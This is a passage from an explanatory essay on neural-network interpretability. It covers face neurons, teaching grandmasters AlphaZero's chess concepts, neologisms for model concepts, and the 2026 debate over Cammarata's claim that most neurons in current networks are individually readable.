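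The team had not expected to find such detectors, although photographers have long used the word "bokeh" for the look of an out-of-focus background. Anyone who reads the description can predict roughly how one of these units will respond to a new photograph. So a feature may lack a name just because nobody has had a reason to talk about it.

High-low frequency detectors may be an unusually easy case. They combine two simple properties in a simple arrangement, and researchers are more likely to publish on an odd unit once they have worked out what it does. We therefore can't judge from this example how many other units would be as easy to describe.

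### What makes a face neuron fire

Neuroscientists have a similar problem naming neurons. The inferior temporal cortex, a part of the monkey brain, contains "face neurons", which fire more strongly for faces than for other objects. The name seemed reasonable even though these neurons also respond somewhat to clocks and round fruit, because they respond more to faces. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, looked for pictures that don't look like faces but activate these neurons as strongly as faces do.

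Feature visualization needs the network's weights, which are not available for a monkey's brain. The team instead used a search procedure called XDream. It shows the monkey a batch of pictures from an image-generating network, records how strongly the neuron fires, and uses the responses to produce the next batch. Over many rounds, the pictures change towards whatever the neuron responds to.

To decide which neurons counted as face neurons, they calculated

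$$\text{FSI} = \frac{r_f - r_{nf}}{r_f + r_{nf}}$$

where r_f is a neuron's average firing rate for faces and r_nf its average rate for other objects, both measured above its background rate. Face neurons had to score above 0.5, which means firing more than three times as strongly for faces. The main analysis used 39 pictures evolved for face neurons and 47 evolved for neurons that preferred other objects.

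The search evolved pictures that made one face neuron fire about 64 times a second above background, compared with about 26 for human faces and 18 for monkey faces. For face neurons in general, evolved pictures were about as effective as photographs of faces.

Bardon and colleagues then showed the pictures to people online in six experiments. As a control, they included "stylized" faces, which are photographs of faces redrawn by the same image-generating network. Three of the experiments gave these averages:

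| Pictures | "Is there a face in this image?" (yes) | Resemblance to a face, from 1 to 5 | Scatter of clicks when asked to find the mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Stylized faces | 84% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The scatter is measured as entropy, which is 0 when everyone clicks in the same place. People evidently did not see faces in most of the evolved pictures, and the stylized faces show that the generator's odd style can't fully explain this. When people had to describe the pictures evolved for face neurons in one word, the most common answers were "monkey" (14%), "dog" (5%) and "art" (5%), while 4% of answers were "face".

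The evolved pictures were still somewhat related to faces. When people chose from five categories that included "face", they picked it 44% of the time for pictures evolved for face neurons and 27% of the time for those evolved for other neurons. Across ordinary photographs, face neurons tended to fire more strongly the more a picture resembled a face, with an average correlation of 0.44. The name "face neuron" is therefore a useful guide to how these neurons respond to ordinary photographs, but not to the evolved pictures, which activated them strongly despite their low ratings.

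The neurons belonged to monkeys, but the raters were people. The raters gave photographs of monkey faces at least 3 out of 5, so the evolved pictures are not simply pictures of monkeys, though a monkey might still see a face in them where a person doesn't.

Bhalla (2022), in *Face neurons and super-normal stimuli*, compares the evolved pictures to an experiment with herring gulls. A chick pecks at the red dot on its parent's bill to get food, and it pecks even more vigorously at a stick with an exaggerated red dot. Bhalla concludes that if a picture without a face can activate a neuron in this exaggerated way, the neuron must respond to a combination of features rather than to "faceness".

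That is right about what triggers the neuron. The gull example also shows that a trigger differs from a purpose, because a stick can trigger the chick's pecking, but the purpose of pecking is to get food from its parents. A neuron that responds to some unnamed combination of shapes could still help a monkey recognise other monkeys, though Bardon's experiments did not test that.

Bhalla also describes an older study in which a network learned to judge from shading whether a surface was convex or concave. Its middle units looked like detectors for edges at particular angles, although the network's task was to judge curvature. Someone who tested them only with lines would probably have called them edge detectors.

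It is less clear what face neurons do respond to. A later study, *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, used photographs of objects that happen to look like faces. The neurons' preference for these objects came mainly from individual parts, which did not need to be arranged like a face. These parts may include dark holes, like those in a leather belt, and round shapes, like an egg yolk. A model fitted only to pictures without real or illusory faces could predict the preference.

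So the parts may have names even if the combination doesn't, which would make a face neuron like unit E, the streak detector. But "responds to dark holes and to round things" could also describe a mixed unit. To tell the two apart, researchers could show the network the holes and the round shapes separately and together. A neuron that fires strongly for either one alone is closer to unit A, which fires for either a beak or a fence, while one that fires strongly only when both appear is closer to unit E.

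### Teaching grandmasters what a chess program has learned

The knowledge inside a chess program is harder to display than a face neuron's trigger, which people can look at. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, "without human supervision", as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) puts it. A 2021 study by McGrath and colleagues, quoted in AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?*, found evidence that AlphaZero's network represents a broad range of human chess concepts, though it could have developed quite different ones.

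Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players don't already have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. They described this work in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the 2025 paper.

They treated a concept as a direction in one of the network's layers. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores possible continuations of the game. The team compared the continuation it preferred with a worse one from the same position, and searched for weights v that satisfy

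$$v \cdot z^{+} > v \cdot z^{-}$$

where z⁺ is the layer's list of activations for a position in the better continuation and z⁻ is the list for the corresponding position in the worse one. They looked for weights that were mostly zero, so that each concept would involve few units.

This search doesn't require anyone to know the concept in advance. An older technique, testing with concept activation vectors, also finds directions, but a researcher has to supply examples of the concept first. Freiesleben (2023) points out in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that the older technique therefore can't find concepts people don't have.

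Many directions that satisfy the condition will be useless or already familiar, so the team applied two filters. To test for novelty, they found the directions that best summarised the network's activations for human games and, separately, for AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those from human games.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that were strong examples of the concept. They kept the concept if this training helped the weaker version choose the right moves in new positions of the same type more than training on other positions did. This was an easy way to discard concepts that were unlikely to help a person.

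Four grandmasters then worked through puzzles in three stages. They first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts. Next they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's solutions. Finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts. Their scores were:

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | New positions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
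| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, which is encouraging because players at this level have already studied chess for most of their lives. But one more right answer in 16 would move someone's score from 38% to 44%. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on unrelated positions, so some of the gain may come from getting used to the format or learning to expect strange moves.

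Even a large, reliable gain wouldn't show what the players had learned. A grandmaster might have picked up a rule of thumb that happens to give the same moves as AlphaZero in these positions. Schut and colleagues used puzzles partly because they avoid the need for a new language, so the scores also can't show whether anyone could put the concept into words.

Been Kim, one of the researchers, still thinks this kind of teaching is worth pursuing. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), summarising a magazine article of 30 November, reports that Kim has redirected a programme of interpretability research towards transferring at least some of a network's knowledge to people. Kim draws on the "zone of proximal development", education researchers' term for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. According to the magazine,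 the grandmasters' comments suggested some explicit understanding of AlphaZero's ideas, though it was hard to judge how complete that understanding was.

The magazine also doubted that the approach would carry over to science, where there is no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle and researchers would want to explain their methods to colleagues. But an equivalent would be easy to make for image networks. Researchers could show birdwatchers pairs of photographs, ask which one activates unit E, and tell them the answer each time. If the birdwatchers became accurate on new photographs, including ones of reeds and grey-tinted flanks, they would have learned the feature whether or not they could describe it. The two-picture tests by Zimmermann and others are similar, but they measure how well people can read a unit from a few examples, not whether people can learn it with practice.

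### Inventing a word for what a model has learned

Another option is to expand the language. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that machines' concepts differ from people's, so existing words will often describe them badly. They propose *neologisms*, new words that both people and models can use. A good neologism would be specific enough to convey precise information and general enough to reuse in other contexts.

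Their experiments used language models, which represent every word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. To add a word, researchers give it an embedding of its own, put the word into requests, and collect responses that show the intended concept. They then adjust the new embedding and leave every other number in the model alone. In its simplest form, training looks for

$$e^{*} = \arg\max_{e} \sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x, e)$$

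where x is a request containing the new word, y is a response that shows the concept, e is the word's embedding, and θ stands for the model's existing weights, which stay fixed. Because nothing else can change, the new word has to work by drawing on what the model already represents.

Hewitt and colleagues successfully trained one word to control the length of a model's responses and another to make them more varied. But length and variety are ordinary human concepts, so this mainly shows that researchers can teach a model a more precise word for something people already understand. Naming a concept that only the model has would be harder, because someone would first need examples of it. The directions extracted from AlphaZero or found by a sparse autoencoder might provide them.

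*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a 2025 follow-up by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, came closer to this. The team asked models to explain the new words in plain English, then checked whether each explanation had the same effect when used in place of the new word. Some explanations contained what the team calls machine-only synonyms, which are existing words that seem unrelated to the concept but change the model's behaviour in a similar way.

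A new word for a feature is only a label until people can apply it. "Unit E" and "3b:379" are already names of sorts, but "high-low frequency detector" is more useful because it comes with a description that lets a reader predict what the unit will do. When a feature has no such description, people might be able to learn a word for it from examples, as children learn the names of colours.

### Would a good enough network arrive at human concepts?

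How many new words researchers will need depends on how far networks and people form the same concepts. One view is that they should form many of the same ones, because both have to predict much of the world with limited resources, and the best way to do that is to represent the world's structure. If that is right, unnamed features are either flaws that better training would remove or real patterns that people could learn to recognise.

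Some evidence supports this. Animals' brains contain curve detectors like those in InceptionV1. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. AlphaZero learned human chess concepts without training on human games. Freiesleben adds that engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, which would not work if the network had learned only quirks of its original training set.

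*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader claim, based on comparing networks trained on pictures with networks trained on text. The better the networks were, the more closely they matched in which things they represented as similar. The match was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1, and the paper leaves open whether the gap is mostly noise or reflects real differences.

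Different networks can also learn the same feature without it matching a concept people already have. Several image networks have high-low frequency detectors, which surprised the people who found them. Networks could converge on a large set of features, only some of which people have words for.

A study of a chess network suggests that the match with human concepts can weaken in a network's deeper layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations", but accuracy could also fall because a concept no longer has to be kept in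 readable form once the network has used it to choose a move.

Freiesleben is sceptical that prediction alone leads to human concepts, partly because there are usually many ways to do a task. A network that has to tell sweaters from shoes could use overall shape, or details that people also notice, such as shoelaces. It could also use a knitted texture that people rarely rely on, or a background colour that happens to be common in the training images. Freiesleben suspects that far more useful concepts exist than people use, and cites the invisible but predictive patterns found by Ilyas and colleagues.

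Human concepts also depend on what people want to do and talk about. "Smartphone" was not a concept a hundred years ago, and Freiesleben suggests that people 100,000 years ago probably had a rich set of hunting concepts that nobody understands today. Some concepts may just be social conventions. Concepts arguably depend on human bodies too. "Chair" groups together objects that look very different because a person can sit on them, and a classifier trained only to match pictures with labels doesn't have that reason to group them.

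So unit E might never get a name, even if its streaks are a real and useful pattern, because few people need to discuss them. But the boundary between human and non-human concepts is not fixed. By Freiesleben's definition, a concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. High-low frequency contrast met that standard by 2021 at the latest. The grandmasters' new chess concepts are a borderline case, because the players could use them to some extent but may not have been able to explain them.

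Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, prefers not to call these features concepts. On Boge's modest account of concepts, having a concept of a colour requires a contrasting colour and contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes, that can combine with either colour. Unit E by itself would fail this test, because it responds to one fixed combination of texture, curve and colour and can't recombine them. Boge would call such a structure a *functional concept proxy*. It can serve some of the functions that a concept serves in human reasoning, but it fails in circumstances where a real concept would not.

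Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unintentional cues from the people around it. Researchers use the horse's name for networks that get the right answer from misleading proxies, which are accidental cues in their data that stop working elsewhere. Boge worries about the opposite case, which he calls the "Actually Smart Hans Problem". A network trained on a huge and poorly understood dataset might make correct predictions that nobody can explain, because its proxies are features that hold up in new data but for which no scientist yet has a concept.

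AlphaFold2, the 2020 version of DeepMind's protein-structure system, is Boge's leading example of how good such predictions can be. It was as accurate as laboratory measurements in about two thirds of cases in a major competition. But Boge quotes a staff member of Foldit, an online game about protein folding, who said AlphaFold had not directly increased understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

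The two kinds of Hans can be hard to tell apart because both score well on familiar data, but testing them on new data from another source helps. If unit E still separated the two sparrows in photographs taken by different people, in different seasons and habitats, it would probably be responding to something about the birds. That would be a reason to trust it, though only on the basis of its record so far. Someone who understood the streaks could also predict where the detector would fail, for example with young birds whose plumage differs.

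According to Newsroom America, Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who applies AI to physics, thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. Krenn hopes that new tools, perhaps based on AI themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Breaking the high-low frequency detectors into pieces worked because people already understood the pieces, which were fine texture and smoothness. It would help less with a solution whose pieces were also unfamiliar.

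## October and November 2026: the cat-and-car neuron is examined again

Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that used superposition to explain why unit 4e:55 responds to both cat faces and car fronts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of 15 October 2026, Cammarata withdraws that explanation. The essay argues that the 2020 team misread both of its examples, 4e:55 and the car signal that spreads into dog detectors, and that people can understand most units in current networks one at a time. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis.

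Cammarata uses "clean" to mean that a network's own structure is coherent enough to read directly, according to Gao Yunyi's report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026). A clean network can still have units that do more than one thing, but researchers don't need to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to untangle it.

### A V shape instead of cats and cars

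Cammarata now thinks 4e:55 detects a V shape. According to Gao, the pictures that activate it include the pointed faces of foxes, flames, the tapering fronts of cars, and jets of water spreading out from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels have the opposite effect.

The flames and water jets are the most informative of these. A cat detector might respond to a fox because it looks like a cat, but a flame has no fur, whiskers or bodywork. The V shape accounts for cats, cars, flames and water jets, whereas the view that 4e:55 mixes cats with cars would need fire and water added to the mixture.

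The unit's negative response to round shapes appears only before the ReLU, which keeps InceptionV1's units from outputting negative numbers. Suppose the unit's weighted sum, before the ReLU, is 6 for a fox's face, 0 for a lawn and −4 for a ball. The unit then outputs 6, 0 and 0, so the next layer receives the same value from it for the ball and the lawn. The −4 is still evidence about what the unit measures, and it would make sense if the unit measures how pointed a shape is.

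Other explanations could account for some of the suppression. Round faces might suppress a cat detector because they belong to other animals. Wheels might suppress a detector for car fronts because they look circular mainly when a car is seen from the side. The effect of balls is harder to explain this way.

The V reading also has to explain why the computed pictures from 2017 and 2020 showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork. Gao reports Cammarata's explanation that feature visualization is designed to produce a high activation, so it adds anything that raises the activation even slightly. ImageNet is full of cats and dogs, and a network trained on it responds strongly to their features, so scraps of fur and whisker get into the picture, and researchers mistook them for what the unit detects.

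Cammarata's team tuned the penalty on unnatural pictures so that the algorithm had to raise the activation in the way real photographs do, and they looked for what suppresses the unit most. Tuning the penalty is sensible but brings back an old problem. The computed picture still depends on a penalty that the researcher chooses, so a team that adjusts it to get pictures that make sense will tend to get them.

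Simple drawings would avoid this. Researchers used drawn curves to confirm the curve detectors and drawn patterns to confirm the high-low frequency detectors. They could test 4e:55 with plain Vs at various angles and sizes, and with a cat's face that has the pointed parts of its outline covered. If the plain Vs didn't activate the unit, that wouldn't prove it mixes cats and cars. It might respond only to Vs that are symmetrical or shaded a certain way, in which case "V shape" would be only an approximate name.

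It would also help to know how much of the unit's activity the V explains. Someone looking for Vs can easily find them in collars, roofs and the forks of trees. Cammarata sorted 800 pictures for curve detector 3b:379 with the activations hidden, to prevent this kind of bias. The same procedure, with a sorter who hasn't heard of the V hypothesis, would show what share of the unit's total output comes from V-shaped things.

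Another check is to compare which units in the layer below activate 4e:55 for a cat and for a car. If 4e:55 detects a V, mostly the same units should activate it for both, probably including detectors for slanting edges that meet. If it mixes two features, detectors for eyes and fur should activate it for the cat, and detectors for headlights or windscreens for the car. Dreyer's and Hesse's teams made this comparison when they split units in ResNet-50.

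If the V reading is right, 4e:55 responds to one shape that nobody had thought to name, rather than to two named concepts. Any list of labels would include "cat" and "car", but it probably wouldn't have a category for foxes, flames and fireboat jets. People who sorted the pictures by object found two concepts, while someone who sorts them by outline may find one. 4e:55 would then be more like unit E in the imaginary bird network, which detects streaks, than unit A, which fires for beaks and fences. Like high-low frequency contrast, the V is easy to understand once someone has pointed it out.

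### Why the computed pictures showed dogs

In the other example from 2020, a clean car detector in layer 4c passes its signal to several units in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. Gao reports that Cammarata's team now thinks these units group things by pose. They respond when an object faces the camera directly and looks symmetrical, whether the object is a dog or a car.

The computed pictures had shown dogs because the network has more units for dogs than for cars, since its training data contains far more dogs. This can mislead. Suppose a pose unit receives input from ten detectors for the faces of different dog breeds, each with a weight of 1, and from one detector for car fronts, with a weight of 3.

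| Picture | Dog detectors that fire | Car detector fires | Total input to the pose unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog facing the camera | 2 | No | 2 |
| Photograph of a car facing the camera | 0 | Yes | 3 |
| Computed picture crowded with dog faces | 10 | No | 10 |

Among real photographs, the car activates the unit more than the dog does. But a computed picture can combine parts of ten breeds, which no real dog can, so the algorithm produces dogs. It is also likely to move towards dogs from the start. When the picture is still mostly noise, a random smudge is more likely to resemble part of a dog than part of a car, because more detectors respond to dogs. Each step then makes the smudge more doglike. Gao describes the algorithm as falling into a basin of dog images and being unable to climb out.

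The team had AI agents trace the signal through the circuit and cut connections to find out what the units do. They found that the car signal, now combined with information that the object faces forwards, continues into later circuits for classifying both cars and dogs.

Car information does pass through the units that looked like dog detectors, but for superposition to be useful, a later layer has to recover the hidden feature. If the car signal adds 1 to each of three dog units, some later unit should respond to all three rising together as evidence of a car. Cammarata writes that "nothing reads that combination". This is a stronger argument than the pose label because it is about the weights and doesn't depend on anyone's description of a picture. The pose units alone also can't distinguish a car from a dog, so a later car detector would need that information from elsewhere.

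Cammarata adds that this was the only circuit of its kind in the 2020 article, and knows of no other published example. The original evidence from a real network was therefore thin, and Elhage's toy model can't make up for that.

### The same network with a newer design

InceptionV1's last layer had the worst reputation. Gao says researchers once estimated that about 5% of its units were understandable. Cammarata blames the network's old-fashioned design, which made its later layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made those layers look even messier than they were.

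To test this, Cammarata trained a version of InceptionV1 with existing design improvements meant to help deep layers learn, keeping the network size and training pictures the same. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of the units in the new version's last layer are easy to interpret. Gao reports similar figures for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design.

A shortage of units doesn't seem to explain the mess, because a network of the same size trained on the same pictures was less messy. Better tools can't fully explain the improvement, because Cammarata also retrained the original design and its deep layers were still messy. So the design itself seems to matter a lot.

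The reason is less clear, because a change of design can affect how features line up with units without creating more room for features. Batch normalization may have done this to AlexNet, as Bau and colleagues suspected. The old InceptionV1 might have had separate directions for cats and cars that didn't line up with its units. That would be a rotation, which differs from both superposition and Cammarata's overflow.

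The last layer may also be an easy place to find readable units. InceptionV1 has 1,024 channels there and sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, so it could almost give each category its own channel. Smaller networks are a better test because they can't do this.

Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. The smaller ones had broader categories, with one unit for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate units for specific cars. This counts against superposition. A feature that marks a single ImageNet category is present in roughly one picture in a thousand, and Elhage's toy network mixed features in every unit when they were that rare. If the toy model is a good guide, a small image network should mix unrelated categories in the same way, but Cammarata reports that it merges related ones.

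### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata's explanation for mixed units is *recursive generalization*. A unit starts by responding to one thing, then extends to something closely related, and then to something related to that. The main example is a neuron in a language model that first detected "iy". During training it began to respond to "diy" as well, and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

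Gao gives a longer chain, apparently as an illustration. A unit that detects yellow rapeseed flowers might come to respond to other yellow things and to round things, then to a dog in a field of the flowers, and eventually to green broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the unit polysemantic.

The idea first appeared in a subsection of the 2021 paper on CLIP, the network with the Spider-Man unit. Cammarata had not then watched units develop during training, but says the pattern has since held in every network examined. Even in the retrained original InceptionV1, the least readable units had grown into neighbouring territory.

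Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions:

| | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Which features share a unit | Ones that rarely occur together and so don't interfere | Ones connected by a chain of small steps |
| What happens in a smaller network | More unrelated features share units | Units cover broader categories |
| What happens during training | No particular order | Each new response grows out of an earlier one |
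| What later layers do | Combine several units to recover a feature | Don't need to recover hidden features |

The training history is probably the fairest test. A finished unit proves little, because someone can link almost any two things by inventing a chain of plausible steps afterwards. Saved copies of a network from different stages of training would show whether "diy" came before "do it yourself". They could also rule out the accidental mixtures that Lecomte et al. described, in which a unit leans towards two unrelated features from the start.

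Recursive generalization doesn't give the neuron a single function. "iy" and "do it yourself" share a history, but no property that would let someone predict one from the other. Under the causal definition of Barez and colleagues, a neuron that affects the network's behaviour for both would still be polysemantic. But if features share a neuron for a reason, researchers can find that reason, whereas they have to learn an arbitrary mixture case by case.

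### Tests on language models

Most of the recent evidence comes from large language models, which predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one that uses a sparse autoencoder. This result weakened one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoders.

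A neuron in most current language models computes something like

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

where x is the list of numbers the layer receives, and g and u are two lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU and stays close to zero when its input is strongly negative, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can have either sign, which means the neuron can be strongly active in a positive or a negative direction. Cammarata calls these two sides the neuron's *poles*. The neuron then adds a × w to the model's running total, where w is a fixed list of numbers.

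#### Counting jobs in Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's team made a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They estimate that roughly nine in ten poles do a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. These results aren't directly comparable because the models, the tools and the standard for success all changed.

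Counting poles also makes the result look cleaner than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole. Even those neurons can do two unrelated things. In the smallest toy model, the beak and the fence shared a unit, one on each side of zero, and an audit that takes each pole separately would count that unit as two poles with one job each.

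In a footnote, Cammarata explains that the percentages depend on where one sets the thresholds, especially for weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to text about the *Titanic* and weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. Whether these count as one job or several is a matter of judgement. The audit's tool also assigned this neuron unrelated jobs because it used only the text before each activation, when often the neuron was signalling that the next word would be "boat".

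The team examined small samples more closely and found that, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata doubts that a single score matters much and says it stayed in the essay because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

#### Goodfire's November paper

Cammarata works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. On 10 November, Goodfire published a more technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studies another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a *mixture of experts*. Its layers contain many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token.

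Tigges and colleagues first tested how much the weak activations matter. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. So if a neuron's weak responses are a confusing mix, as those of image units often are, researchers may not lose much by ignoring them.

Next, they sorted each neuron's activations by circuit, meaning which earlier neurons had driven it and how its output affected later neurons. Activations with similar circuits form a *mode*. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. This method resembles that of Dreyer and colleagues, but it also takes into account the effect on later neurons. It can assign a neuron one function even when the texts that activate it look unrelated.

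Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model used these descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time. But it only had to tell passages where the neuron fired from random text, which is fairly easy. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, a vaguer description like "something about the American West" might do nearly as well. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron token by token. Replacing the real activations with the simulated ones undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. This covered only strong activations, but it tests whether the description captures what the model needs.

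Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. They claim that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions that a short description can cover.

#### Does the sparsity hold in other models?

The 2.9% figure came from one model, so a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, turned the question round. They allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for every token. These are their results for four families of models without experts:

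| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many. Whether models become cleaner as they grow therefore depends on whether one measures the share of neurons or the number.

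The counting rule also matters for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left intact a shared expert that is active for every token. With the shared expert included, they kept about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same limit.

Sparsity is separate from readability, so none of this shows that the neurons are unreadable. A model could need few neurons per token even if every one of them were a mixture. The group says a study of Cammarata's 90% claim will follow.

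#### Looking at what a neuron adds

On 23 November, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' output to other layers.

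One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for a question about the author of a Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Someone who saw only the questions would take it for a textbook polysemantic neuron. An automated description of when it fires didn't mention the name.

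Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This measures something different from Cammarata's 90%, so it isn't a more extreme version of the same result. The "John" neuron counts as clean here because its output is the same each time, although its inputs have little in common except the name. The figure is also a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one function.

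Looking at a neuron's output works well for language models because the output is often close to a word. An image unit such as 4e:55 sends its output to hundreds of other units, and someone still has to work out what those units detect. Part 2 of the study tests whether neurons can be used to detect harmful text.

A clean set of neurons would also not rule out superposition elsewhere in the same model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that overlapping features would create too much interference among the neurons. But Linsefors expects something like superposition in the running total that neurons read from and add to, which has to carry far more information relative to its size. If that is right, Elhage's explanation may be correct for a part of the network that the October and November studies didn't audit.

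### The critics and Cammarata's replies

Cammarata's essay attracted a lot of praise, but some interpretability researchers thought it went too far. MIT Technology Review interviewed or quoted several of them for a 19 October article, which Newsroom America summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026).

Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. "Hunch" was a fair description of the language-model claims in October, when the evidence was a preliminary audit. The November papers added methods and measurements, but neither shows that recursive generalization is the cause of mixed units.

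Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. This needn't conflict with the 90% figure, because someone can know that a neuron detects the *Titanic* without knowing how a model produces an answer. By inneratom-ai's count, fully explaining a single token in the largest Gemma could involve 286,000 neurons. Correct labels for all of them would not explain much until someone worked out how the neurons work together.

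Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. Many researchers already used neurons alongside other methods, which supports his view. Cammarata argues that the field built its tools around the assumption that neurons were hopeless, and that much of this effort was unnecessary.

According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far, that the good news is limited and not a full solution, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The last point is important because the case for sparse autoencoders rests on combinations. If important features are spread over many neurons, clear labels for each neuron could still miss them.

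Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result, since its business depends on people being able to understand models. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to want outside tests, especially when so much depends on thresholds that the researchers set themselves, but it isn't evidence that the figures are wrong.

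Outsiders can run such tests only on models they have access to. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody knows whether the methods apply to the leading laboratories' unpublished designs. The author thinks at least some of the methods probably do.

### How this fits with earlier tests on people

Cammarata claimed that newer designs are much easier to read. That is hard to reconcile with the two-picture experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which no newer network was easier to read than InceptionV1. A unit's depth in the network usually made little difference either, although InceptionV1's last layer was supposed to be nearly unreadable.

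Part of the conflict may come from the task, which is poor at detecting mixed units. The experiment could therefore have missed the improvement Cammarata describes.

In other experiments, Colin and colleagues found that people interpreted combinations of units more accurately than single units in ResNet-50 and VGG-16. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared single neurons in AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, and found that the components gave a more complete and more interpretable account of the network.

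All three networks date from 2015 or earlier, so Cammarata could reply that they have the same design problems as the original InceptionV1. Researchers could test this by showing people units and combinations from the old and the retrained InceptionV1, mixed together and unlabelled, with pictures from the middle of each one's range as well as the top. If Cammarata is right, combinations should have a clear advantage in the old network and little or none in the new one.

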